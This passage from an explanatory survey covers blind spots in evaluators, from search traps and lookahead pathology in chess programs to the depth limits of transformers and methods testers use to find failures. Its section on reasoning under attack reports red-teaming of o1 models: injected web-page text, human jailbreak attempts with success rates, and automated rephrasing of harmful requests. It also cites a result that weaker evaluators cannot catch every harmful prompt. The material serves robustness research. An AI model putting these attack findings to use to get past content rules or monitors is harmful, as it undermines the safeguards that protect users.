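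Of 50 complete grandmaster games, 52% had at least one position where eight-ply and two-ply minimax searches disagreed significantly about the value of the best move. This is a share of games, so it is not comparable with the 12% of positions above. It also measures what a two-ply search misses, and the study did not run UCT on the same positions.

Sampling can find a soft trap if the sampled games are played well enough. In the example position, a single two-ply search missed the correct pawn move, but the results of playouts between two players that each searched two plies pointed to it. Such playouts take far more computation than random ones, so the program can make fewer visits.

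### Traps in stronger programs

Plain UCT with random playouts is a weak chess player, and a better evaluation function only partly fixes this. Ramanujan and colleagues replaced the playouts with the evaluation function of GNU Chess. With only 100 visits, the new version scored 85.5% against the old one with 10,000. But even with 50,000 visits, it was only about as strong as a two-ply minimax search that used the same evaluation function. When neither side had any chess knowledge, UCT scored 94% against a four-ply minimax search that used random playouts. Minimax therefore gained far more than UCT from a good evaluation function, which suggests that something in the structure of chess works against averaging.

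Averaging also has the advantage of making search less sensitive to a neural network's occasional large errors. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), which introduced AlphaZero, points out that minimax passes the largest of these errors up to the root, while errors in a large group of positions tend to cancel out in an average. AlphaZero's network also proposes likely moves, and the selection rule gives those moves a larger bonus. This helps when the network's proposals are good, but leaves fewer visits for a strong move that it rates poorly.

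Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's design, on Plaskett's Puzzle. In this endgame study, White gives up a knight and forces mate in 15 moves. After searching 60 million positions, Leela still rated White as losing by several pawns. It had devoted 92.5% of its search to a knight capture and only 7.4% to the winning knight check. Stockfish, which uses alpha-beta search, found the mate in about 24 minutes on an ordinary processor.

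Once the researchers played the first move for Leela, it found the mate after searching 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed around 500 million. In the original search, Leela spent 7.4% of its 60 million positions on that move, or about 4.4 million, so it may have stopped not far short of the solution. The problem was mainly how it divided its visits among the moves. This is a single puzzle, composed to mislead, and its mate is much deeper than the traps of 2010.

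Shallow traps are easier to deal with. MCTS-Solver extends Monte Carlo tree search by marking positions as won or lost once the search has proved them. It then passes the exact result up the tree in place of the average. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Heuristic Evaluations using Implicit Minimax Backups* (2014) reports that an efficient version handles shallow traps even with random playouts. The paper also describes a failed attempt to construct a trap in the board game Breakthrough that would show the benefit of its own method. Playouts that preferred decisive moves and good captures already seemed to be enough. In *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero*, Czech, Korus and Kersting (2020) added a revised solver and some random exploration to an AlphaZero-style chess engine and measured significant improvements, though they also changed other parts of the search.

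Another option is to run small minimax searches inside the tree. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), such hybrids avoid shallow traps better but depend heavily on the search depth and the rule for starting a minimax search. Proving a win also doesn't help against soft traps, in which the opponent gains an advantage but the game continues.

### When more search makes decisions worse

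All the failures so far would disappear with enough visits. But in lookahead pathology, a program chooses well with a small budget and worse with a larger one. Researchers discovered the effect in the 1980s in artificial games where deeper minimax searches led to worse decisions. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2024) examines whether UCT can behave the same way.

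Critical win-loss games are a family of games invented for this purpose. Every position is a win for one of two players, Max and Min, and has b legal moves. If the player to move is losing, every move loses. If the player to move is winning, one move chosen at random keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with probability γ, the critical rate. At γ = 0, every move from a winning position keeps the win, and at γ = 1 only one does.

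Let w be the share of positions at some depth that Max wins. If Max is to move, a fraction k of the moves from each won position keep the win on average, where

k = 1 − γ(1 − 1/b),

and no move rescues a lost position. The share one ply deeper is therefore kw. If Min is to move, the same reasoning applies to the positions that Min wins, so the next share is 1 − k(1 − w).

With two moves per position and γ = 1, k is 1/2. Max is to move at the root and has one right move and one wrong one. After either move Min is to play, and the shares of positions that Max wins develop as follows:

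| Further plies | Below the right move | Below the wrong move | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.3125 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.6875 | 0.65625 | 0.031 |

Each ply multiplies the difference by k, regardless of which player is to move, so the difference after m plies is k^m. Five plies down, the positions below the winning move look almost the same as those below the losing move.

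This harms UCT because its averages include every position it has visited. If it fills the tree evenly, each layer holds twice as many positions as the one above, and the deep layers that say almost nothing about the right move dominate the average. Suppose the static evaluation is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The right move's lead in the average then shrinks faster than the random error does:

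| Positions evaluated below each move | Lead of the right move | Typical random error in the lead | Chance of choosing the right move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.43 | 0.16 | over 99% |
| 63 | 0.095 | 0.053 | 96% |
| 2,047 | 0.0054 | 0.0094 | 72% |
| 65,535 | 0.00024 | 0.0017 | 56% |

Nguyen and Ramanujan's theorem covers the case γ = 1. It states that UCT with a budget of N nodes shows lookahead pathology, even if it knows the true value of every position it visits, whenever

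c ≥ √(N³ / (2 ln N)).

This requires a c of about 330 for N = 100 and about 233,000 for N = 10,000, whereas the 2010 chess experiments used 0.4. A constant this large makes the bonus outweigh any difference between averages, so UCT always visits the least-visited move and fills the tree layer by layer. The proof relies on the two shares becoming equal in the limit. In the two-move example, a small lead remains at every finite depth, so with perfect evaluations UCT errs only when it has filled the last layer unevenly.

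The theorem alone would tell us little about the programs people use, but the researchers also found the effect in experiments with much lower values of c. For each combination of settings, they generated 500 games, each 50 plies deep, and ran UCT with budgets from 10 to 100,000 visits. They drew the static evaluations from the chess engine Stockfish's values for won and lost positions. At γ = 1, larger budgets led to worse decisions for every value of c, every number of moves per position and both kinds of evaluation they tried. At γ = 0.9, the effect appeared mainly with many moves per position and a large c, and at γ = 0.5 it almost vanished.

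The formula for k fits this pattern. When each position has many moves, k is close to 1 − γ, so each further ply leaves about half of the difference at γ = 0.5 but only a tenth at γ = 0.9. Ordinary constants are enough at γ = 1, probably because once the averages are nearly equal, even a small bonus decides where the next visit goes, so UCT spreads its visits evenly.

Averaging is not the only cause. In the extended version of the paper, Nguyen and Ramanujan also found pathology when they ran minimax with alpha-beta pruning on the same games, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 and above.

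### From synthetic games to real ones

Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled chess positions at plies 10 and 36, about 20,000 per histogram, to find out whether real games have high critical rates. They used 20-ply Stockfish searches in place of the true values and measured the critical rate as the share of alternative moves that changed the winner. The rate was above 0.9 in 40–50% of the positions. At ply 36, most positions had a rate either below 0.1 or above 0.9.

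These figures probably overstate how unforgiving chess is. The method ignores draws and counts every position as a win for the side Stockfish rates as ahead, even if the lead is only a tenth of a pawn. Any move by White that changes a lead of a tenth of a pawn into a deficit of the same size therefore counts as a losing blunder, although both positions may be draws.

The synthetic games also lack the continuity of chess. If White loses a queen for nothing, White is a queen down in almost every position that follows, so the average evaluation below that move stays low however deep the search goes. In a critical win-loss game, a lost position has no such lasting effect, because the evaluation depends only on who is winning at that moment, and at γ = 1 random play changes the winner constantly. Earlier work on minimax found that pathology is most pronounced when neighbouring positions have unrelated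 values, and that it is not widespread in real games.

Results from Mancala, a game in which players move stones around two rows of pits, support the same conclusion. In *Trade-Offs in Sampling-Based Adversarial Planning*, Ramanujan and Selman (2011) found that a minimax player that searched at least two plies deeper than its opponent always played significantly better in the opening phase. They also reproduced an earlier result in which a one-ply search beat a five-ply search in a modified Mancala with artificially noisy evaluations. The effect disappeared when they made the evaluations more accurate at greater depth. Nguyen and Ramanujan found few signs of pathology in UCT on the artificial games where researchers had first found it in minimax, although they could test only small versions.

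Nobody has yet shown that searching longer makes UCT's decisions worse in a real game, and Nguyen and Ramanujan leave the question open. The possibility matters to testers because they often use a longer run of the same search to estimate the true value. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend measuring how often the program chooses correctly at several search budgets before relying on it. To do this, a tester needs some positions whose values are known from another source, such as a proof or an endgame tablebase.

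## What a network of fixed depth cannot compute in one pass

Unlike a search program, which can use more visits on a hard position, a neural network that returns a score in a single pass performs the same number of sequential steps for every input. Most language models are transformers, which work this way. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, and updates these lists in a fixed series of layers. In each layer, the network combines information from different tokens, a step called attention, and then does a short calculation for each token with the result. To give a score, it converts the last token's list into a single number.

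The network processes all positions at the same time, so a longer text adds parallel work but no layers. A network with 32 layers has 32 rounds to build on earlier results, whether the text has ten words or ten thousand. If the right score depends on a chain of steps that each need the previous step's result, the network may not be able to complete a long chain in one pass.

### From layers to circuits

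Theorists make this precise with circuits, networks of simple gates that turn input bits into an output bit. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is the number of steps the circuit takes if gates work in parallel wherever they can. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so a general method needs a family of circuits, one for every length n.

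TC0 is the class of yes-or-no problems that a family of circuits, one for each input length n, can solve with the same depth at every length and a size that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The circuits use threshold gates, which output 1 if at least a set number of their inputs are 1. A gate can take any number of inputs, so one gate can decide whether most of a million bits are 1.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that circuits of this kind can reproduce whatever a transformer computes in one pass. Each layer becomes a stack of gates with a fixed depth, and the number of layers is fixed, so the total depth is fixed too. Threshold gates can compute the averages that attention takes over the whole text. The proof assumes that the network stores each number to about log n bits of precision, enough to record a position in the text. *Transformers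 in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond anything practical, so rounding does not cause the limit.

The class NC1 contains TC0. Its circuits use gates with at most two inputs each, but their depth may grow with the logarithm of n, so doubling the input length adds a fixed number of levels. Most theorists believe that some problems in NC1 lie outside TC0, though nobody has proved it.

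The hardest problems in NC1 are called complete. Very simple circuits can translate any other problem in the class into a complete one, so a constant-depth solution to one complete problem would give constant-depth solutions to all of NC1. If the conjecture is true, no such solution exists, and a one-pass transformer must get a complete problem wrong on infinitely many inputs. If it failed on only finitely many, a constant-depth circuit could correct those mistakes from a stored table. The argument does not show what share of inputs fail.

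### Five cups

Following five objects through a series of swaps is a complete problem for NC1. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, use it as their standard example. Suppose that cups A to E stand in places 1 to 5:

| Swap | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Places 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| Places 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| Places 4 and 2 | C D E B A |

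Cup A ends in place 5. If the first two swaps happen in the opposite order, it ends in place 3, so counting how often each swap occurs is not enough to find the cup. A light switch is easier to track because its final state depends only on whether the number of presses is odd or even, which threshold gates can work out by counting.

Order also matters with four cups, but that problem has a constant-depth solution. The shuffles of four cups break down into stages within which order makes no difference, so counting works stage by stage. The shuffles of five cups don't break down this way.

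A parallel machine can shorten the chain but not eliminate it. It combines swaps 1 and 2 into one shuffle while combining swaps 3 and 4 into another, then combines the two shuffles in the next round. Eight swaps take three rounds, 1,000 take ten and a million take twenty. A network with a fixed number of layers can complete only a limited number of rounds, so some sequences of swaps are too long for it.

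The same chain of swaps can be written in other forms. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal translate each swap into 12 chess moves, which shows that working out a position from a list of "from" and "to" squares is also NC1-complete. A program that exchanges the values of its variables can encode the problem too. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) proves that following five or more objects through a video is equally hard.

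### How long is long enough

The conjecture is a gap in the argument. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that TC0 could even equal P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input length. Few theorists expect this, but nobody has ruled it out.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, avoid relying on the conjecture by using a different task. The network looks up a value in one table, uses it to look up a value in the next, and so on for L tables. They prove that the size of a transformer with L layers must grow as a power of the input length to do this, while a far smaller transformer can do it with one more layer. Their proof covers decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models, in which each token can draw only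 on earlier ones.

This shows that depth matters whether or not the conjecture is true, but it guarantees failure only on inputs far longer than any real input. With two layers, the theorem applies only when the number of tokens is at least the 256th power of the network's width (attention heads times numbers per head times bits per number).

The TC0 argument gives no failure length at all. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that it concerns inputs that grow without limit, and that a transformer may solve the same problems easily when they are short. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculate how many layers are enough for a given length. For any process with a finite number of states, including the cups, some transformer with

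4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers gives the right answer for up to n steps. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 steps and 80 layers for 262,144. The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, apparently because it leaves out the rounding. Either way, these are lengths that a network could handle with ideal weights, and training may not find those weights.

To see what training does find, they trained networks with 6 to 24 layers to combine rearrangements of five items. For each depth, they recorded the longest sequence on which the best network was still at least 95% accurate. The results fit the line

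layers = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8,

which gives about 23 steps for 6 layers and 310 for 24. Doubling the length therefore costs about five layers. Making a six-layer network twice as wide added only about seven steps.

General-purpose language models can fail much sooner. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) gave Qwen3.8-27B lists of events that each rearranged five items. When the model answered without visible reasoning, it got 3 of 100 two-event lists right and usually copied the latest event. By the formula above, nine layers are enough for two events, so the depth limit cannot explain this result. The model had probably never learned to combine the events in one pass. A scorer that fails a swap test has a blind spot, but the test alone does not show that depth is the cause.

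### Lengthening the chain

A tester can change only the number of swaps, keeping the number of cups, the wording and the question the same. An ordinary program can find the true answer easily for any number of swaps by applying them one at a time. The true answer is rarely so easy to compute in chess or essay grading. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) uses a prompt of this kind, with five labelled items and an adjustable number of swaps.

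Adding swaps also lengthens the text, and a model may read long texts badly. To separate the two effects, the tester can pad the shorter chains with sentences that don't move anything, so that all documents have the same length. If accuracy still falls as the number of swaps rises, the longer chain of swaps is causing the drop.

A scorer can also be right by guessing, with a one in five chance of naming the correct place for one cup. The full arrangement has 120 possibilities, but an even number of swaps can produce only 60 of them and an odd number only the other 60. The tester can propose a final arrangement and ask the scorer whether it is correct. A wrong proposal should take the correct arrangement and move three cups around in a circle. If it only exchanged two, the scorer could reject it by counting swaps without following any cup.

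Testing many lengths also helps. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) suggests that transformers learn largely separate solutions for each sequence length, so a model that succeeds with 100 swaps may still fail with 60.

A four-cup version has a constant-depth solution, but it may still be a poor control. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal found that trained transformers also needed more layers for longer sequences on a comparable order-dependent problem within TC0. Transformers may be unable to express the shallow solution, or training may fail to find it. A recurrent network, which updates a stored state after each item, learned all these tasks at any length with a single layer.

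### Written reasoning

Many language models now write out intermediate steps first, known as a chain of thought, instead of answering in one pass. The network runs again for each new token, with everything written so far as its input. In the cups example, the model can write down the arrangement after every swap, so each stage only has to apply one swap to the latest arrangement.

How much a transformer gains from writing out intermediate steps depends on how many it writes. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that a number of steps proportional to log n adds little, and later proofs place such transformers within TC0. A number of steps proportional to n is enough for any process with finitely many states, including the cups. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in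 P. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) also proves that a linear number of steps is enough for five objects. These results, too, show what a network could do with suitable weights.

Reasoning therefore moves the limit from layers to tokens. Lee measured this with documents in which five people exchange rooms 100, 300 or 1,000 times. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote a median of 3,092, 9,037 and 27,661 reasoning tokens respectively, or about 30 per exchange at every length. Nemotron-3-Ultra reached its limit of 32,768 output tokens on every 1,000-exchange document without answering. With the same limit, Claude Sonnet 5.5 would run out of tokens just before 1,200 exchanges if it kept to its rate.

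At 1,000 exchanges, three of the ten models got all five documents right by reasoning alone: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Two others got four right, one got a single document right, and four got none. One document happened to end with everyone in their original room, so a model could get it right by answering that nobody had moved. Five documents is also a small sample, since a model that solves 55% of such documents would have about a 5% chance of getting all five right.

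Lee also gave seven of these ten models a simpler job with the same 1,000-exchange documents. Each model read the document in pieces of 50 lines and listed who had exchanged rooms, while a separate program applied the exchanges. All seven got all five documents right. The models could evidently read the individual lines, which suggests that the earlier failures came from losing track of the result, although the short pieces also made reading easier. A simple text-matching rule with the same kind of program did equally well, so a tester needs no language model when the format is fixed.

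Long reasoning accumulates mistakes even without a token limit, because the chance of at least one wrong step grows with the number of steps. When Qwen3.8-27B wrote out its reasoning, its score on lists of two events rose from 3 to 96 correct answers out of 100, and it was right on every list of 8, 16 and 32 events. At 256 events, it tracked every step correctly on only one of four lists, although it never ran out of tokens.

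### More reasoning under attack

The cups are a fixed puzzle, whereas an attacker can keep adjusting the input until the model makes a mistake. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether more reasoning helps against such attacks. They varied the reasoning time of o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models, without giving them special training against the attacks.

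In the clearest tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem or answer a question from a web page, while an attacker who controlled part of the text tried to force a particular wrong answer. For a given amount of effort, the attacker's success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer. In some cases it rose at first, probably because a model that hardly reasons cannot follow the attacker's pattern either.

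Zaremba and colleagues also had forty people try to make o1-preview break its content rules, without telling them how long the model was reasoning. The testers collected 20 successful prompts at each of five levels, then tried each prompt at the other four:

| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
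| Success rate of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The success rate per attempt fell from about 9% at the lowest level to about 4% at the highest. This roughly doubles the number of attempts an attacker needs but does not stop one who can keep trying. With only 20 successes per level, the small differences in attempts among the middle three levels mean little.

More reasoning did not help much when the rules were open to interpretation, since a model cannot settle what a vague rule means by thinking longer. An automated attacker that rephrased harmful requests succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this mainly to a mismatch between the grader and the model's rules, because the rephrased requests often no longer broke those rules.

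The benefit of extra reasoning also depends on the model and on what the attacker can see. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) argues that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, because the attacked input then looks more like its training data. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models benefit too. But when the attacker could read the intermediate reasoning, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

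Longer reasoning can reduce accuracy even when nobody is adapting the input. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, wrote 2,500 questions that mention two objects, add irrelevant numerical statements and ask how many objects there are. The answer is always two. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. With five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30%.

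DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell with longer reasoning when Gema and colleagues let the model choose how long to reason and ranked five answers to each question by length, but not when they requested a particular amount of reasoning. DeepSeek R1 may therefore have written more because it was already confused. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell under both conditions, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning itself caused the drop. Its reasoning often reached the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant numbers.

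These models are from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. On standard arithmetic tests, the same models stayed accurate when they reasoned longer, so a tester using only those tests would have missed the problem.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that an evaluator with much less computing power than the model it guards cannot, in general, catch every harmful prompt.

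## How testers search for blind spots

Even when a proof shows that an evaluator must fail on some inputs, testers still have to find those inputs. They can rerun the evaluator with a larger budget, make small changes to an input that should not affect its value, or look for contradictions between the evaluator's answers. In games, they can also build an opponent by hand or train one.

The methods a tester can use depend on their access to the evaluator. With black-box access, the tester submits inputs and sees only the final output, such as a move or a score. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) define gray-box access in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* as the ability to run the evaluator's network on any input without reading its weights, the numbers set during training. With white-box access, the tester can also read the weights and follow the calculation inside the network.

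### Running the evaluator again with a larger budget

A budget sweep gives the evaluator the same inputs at several budgets, for example 100, 200, 400 and so on up to 3,200 visits. It needs only black-box access and a way to set the budget. If each budget is double the last, the whole sweep takes less than twice the compute of the largest run alone. Inputs whose value changes a lot between budgets are worth examining first.

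The shape of the change helps to identify the cause, though usually only together with a second test:

| Cause | What happens to the error as the budget grows | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| The decisive event lies beyond the horizon | It stays, then vanishes once the search reaches the event | Make the line two plies longer and see whether the error lasts two plies longer |
| The budget goes to the wrong place | It shrinks slowly and irregularly | Play the neglected move and start the search from there |
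| The evaluator misrepresents the input | It levels off above zero | Change only the suspected feature, such as the length of an essay |
| Nobody checks the property | It levels off or never moves | Supply the missing source or the missing kind of test |

With language models, a sweep also has to separate random error from a blind spot. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, had two small open models write 128 answers to each problem and then score their own answers. They took every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer and counted an error when the incorrect one scored at least as high. By repeating the scoring 20 times at each budget, they estimated the probability p of an error for each pair. They then split it into two parts:

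p = p² + p(1 − p).

The average error is the sum of the squared bias and the variance. An average error of 30% can arise in different ways. If every pair has a probability p = 0.3 of coming out wrong, the squared bias is 0.09 and the variance is 0.21, and averaging more scores should correct most pairs. If 30% of the pairs come out wrong every time and the rest never do, the squared bias is 0.30 and the variance is zero, so averaging changes nothing.

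As the scoring budget grew, variance generally fell, while bias fell at first and then levelled off. Buvanesh and colleagues extrapolate that bias would eventually make up 91% to 99% of the error. That share is less informative than it looks, because averaging enough scores fixes the order of almost every pair, and any remaining error is then bias by definition. The size of the remaining error matters more, and it was sizeable. Even with the best scoring method, the models picked a correct answer 14.3 percentage points less often, on average, than one appeared among their 128 answers. How the budget was used also affected where bias levelled off, since scoring each answer alone left more bias than scoring several side by side.

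*Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) found that larger compute budgets generally help language-model evaluators. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), judges that reason before answering were more robust on factual content but were still susceptible to judging biases.

A budget sweep misses a flaw that persists at larger budgets, because the evaluator gives the same verdict at every budget and so looks sound. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) found that a model's characteristic errors persist when it writes an answer, reasons further and evaluates its own work. When the model compared its own candidate answers, it strongly favoured the later, more elaborate one. Chess engines have the same problem with fortresses, which are drawn positions that an engine can keep scoring as winning even when it searches deeper.

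A curve can also stay flat until just before the correction, as it did in some of UCT's level-7 traps, so a tester who stopped early could conclude that the evaluator misrepresents the input when it actually divides its budget badly. Where lookahead pathology occurs, runs with smaller budgets are more accurate, so the run with the largest budget is the wrong reference.

### Changes that should not matter

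Testers can also alter an input without changing its true value and check whether the evaluator's value changes. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested KataGo this way in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* In Go, players place stones to surround territory, and a stone placed deep inside territory that one side already controls usually achieves nothing. The researchers added one or two such stones to positions from recorded games.

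They used a stronger version of KataGo, with 800 visits per position, as an examiner. A change counted as a successful attack on the value if it met three conditions:

- The examiner's estimated chance of winning moved by at most 0.1.
- Before the change, the tested program was within 0.15 of the examiner.
- After the change, it was off by at least 0.5.

The condition on the original position excludes positions that were already too hard for the program. In a separate attack on the program's choice of move, the stones had to make it switch from a good move to one that lost at least 0.5.

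Each game offered about 600,000 altered positions on average, far too many for the examiner to evaluate. If a position meets the conditions, the program's new value must differ from the examiner's *original* value by at least 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. For example, if the examiner gave the original position 0.9 and the program gives the altered one 0.7, the difference is only 0.2, so the tester can discard the altered position without running the examiner again. This shortcut removed more than 99% of the candidates, and the full method was usually over 100 times faster than brute force.

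Lan and colleagues then varied KataGo's budget on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program, had played against itself. With up to two added stones, the search succeeded in the following shares of games:

| KataGo's visits | Attack on the value | Attack on the move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 95% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

A game counts as a success if the search finds at least one failure in it, so 58% means the search succeeded in 11 of the 19 games, not that KataGo misjudges 58% of positions. Attacking the value also took far more searching as visits increased, from an average of 41 examiner runs per game at one visit to about 43,000 at 50 visits.

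Because the examiner also used a KataGo network, it could share the blind spot and miss the failure. To reduce this risk, the researchers made it consider the move that had been best before they added the stones. They also showed 100 examples to three amateur players, who quickly confirmed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. The amateurs could see that the program's new move was wrong in every example where it played without search, but in only 70% of those where it used search.

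Wang and colleagues object that these positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network also receives the recent moves, and the altered history implies that KataGo has just played a pointless stone. An attacker who could force such a move would have easier ways to win. Lan and colleagues' results support the point about history. When they averaged the network's recommendations over two orderings of the recent moves, the success rate of the one-stone attack on its choice of move fell from 84% to 58%, so part of the blind spot depended on the order of the moves rather than the stones on the board.

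### Contradictions between answers

A tester who has no stronger examiner can still catch an evaluator in a contradiction. A forecaster who gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup had to give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turn this into a general rule. The tester finds a relation P between inputs that guarantees a relation Q between their true values, then looks for cases where

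P(x₁, x₂, …) holds but Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …) does not,

where f(x) is the evaluator's answer. Each violation proves that at least one of the answers is wrong, though not which one.

Testers ran consistency checks on Leela Chess Zero, which scores positions from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Rotating or mirroring a board with no pawns and no castling rights cannot change the result. With a search budget of 400 visits per position, Leela's scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 random positions, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Raising the budget eightfold cut failures across the checks by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

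Sampling positions at random is an inefficient way to find rare contradictions, so Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the positions with the largest contradictions and varies them to produce new ones. At 1,600 visits, the algorithm raised the share of differences above 0.75 from 0.01% to as much as 0.2%. This shifted the search towards severe failures, but it found fewer differences above 0.05 than random sampling did.

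White-box access made it much easier to change the predictions of a legal classifier, which read the facts of a case and predicted whether a court would find a human rights violation. When researchers reworded a random fact, the prediction rarely changed. They then used the classifier's attention values to pick the fact it weighted most. Rewording that fact reversed the prediction in half of the cases where the classifier had predicted no violation.

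The same paper reports a test of GPT-4 on questions about the future. In 10.9% of pairs, the probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2. Telling it to consider both questions together cut this share to 2.9%, but contradictions between rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Fixing one kind of inconsistency may therefore leave others in place. Random error, measured by asking identical questions repeatedly, accounted for less than 20% of the strong contradictions between rewordings.

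*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures contradictions by the profit a trader could make from them. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election. A trader can sell it a ticket on each party for 60 cents, with each ticket paying $1 if that party wins. The trader collects $1.20, pays out at most $1 and keeps at least 20 cents. The measure is available immediately, and it correlated with the forecasters' later Brier scores, which average the squared gap between forecast and outcome.

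Testers can run a similar check on judges that compare answers in pairs. A judge that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo broke this rule, generally more as the compared models came closer in quality. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo broke it more than GPT-4-Turbo did.

Passing such checks proves little. An evaluator that scored every chess position as 0 would never contradict itself on rotated boards.

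### Exploitability and its lower bound

In a game, exploitability measures the harm that errors can do. Let σ be the fixed strategy under test, τ an opponent's strategy, and u(τ, σ) the opponent's average gain per game. If v is what the opponent would gain under perfect play by both sides, then

exploitability of σ = max u(τ, σ) − v,

where the maximum is over every possible τ. A strategy that reaches the maximum is a best response.

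In rock-paper-scissors, let a win be worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Perfect play gives v = 0. Suppose a player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%:

| Opponent always plays | Wins | Losses | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Paper | 40% | 30% | +0.1 |
| Scissors | 30% | 40% | −0.1 |

Mixing these replies only averages their gains, so constant paper is a best response and the player's exploitability is 0.1 per game.

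A tester who tried only rock and scissors would gain nothing and might conclude that the player had no weakness. No attack can gain more than the best one, so the gain from any attack is a lower bound on exploitability, apart from sampling error. A failed attack therefore doesn't rule out a large weakness. In Go or poker nobody can try every strategy, so testers settle for lower bounds.

### A best response built by hand

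Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, built such an attack for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player holds two private cards and bets over four rounds as shared cards appear. The competition version has more than 10^160 decision points, so computing an exact best response is infeasible.

Their method, local best response, needs gray-box access. The tester must be able to find out how likely the program is to take each action with each of the 1,326 possible private hands. At the start, every hand compatible with the tester's own cards is equally likely. After each of the program's actions, the tester multiplies the probability of each hand by the chance that the program would have acted that way with it, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The tester now has exact odds on the program's cards and chooses the action with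 the highest expected gain, assuming that nobody will raise afterwards.

Suppose the pot holds 10 big blinds (the big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets) and the tester can either check, which costs nothing, or bet 10. The tester would win 40% of the time after a check, for an expected gain of 4. In response to a bet, the program would fold half the time, and the tester would beat the remaining hands 30% of the time. The bet is therefore worth

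0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10) = 4.5,

so the tester bets.

Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the annual computer poker competitions, mostly over 100,000 hands per setting. All four lost more than 3.18 big blinds per hand, whereas a program that folded every hand would lose only 0.75. The competition had not revealed this problem, because the top three programs of 2016 differed by less than 0.024 big blinds per hand in their matches against each other. Much of the loss came from the programs treating similar hands as identical to save memory.

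The test took a moderate amount of time, up to eight hours for each batch of 1,000 hands in the slowest setting. The bound depends heavily on how the tester sets up the attack. Against one program, it was 0.62 big blinds per hand when the attack could bet from the start and 5.06 when it had to wait until the third round. The bound was lower without the wait because the attack bet large amounts too early.

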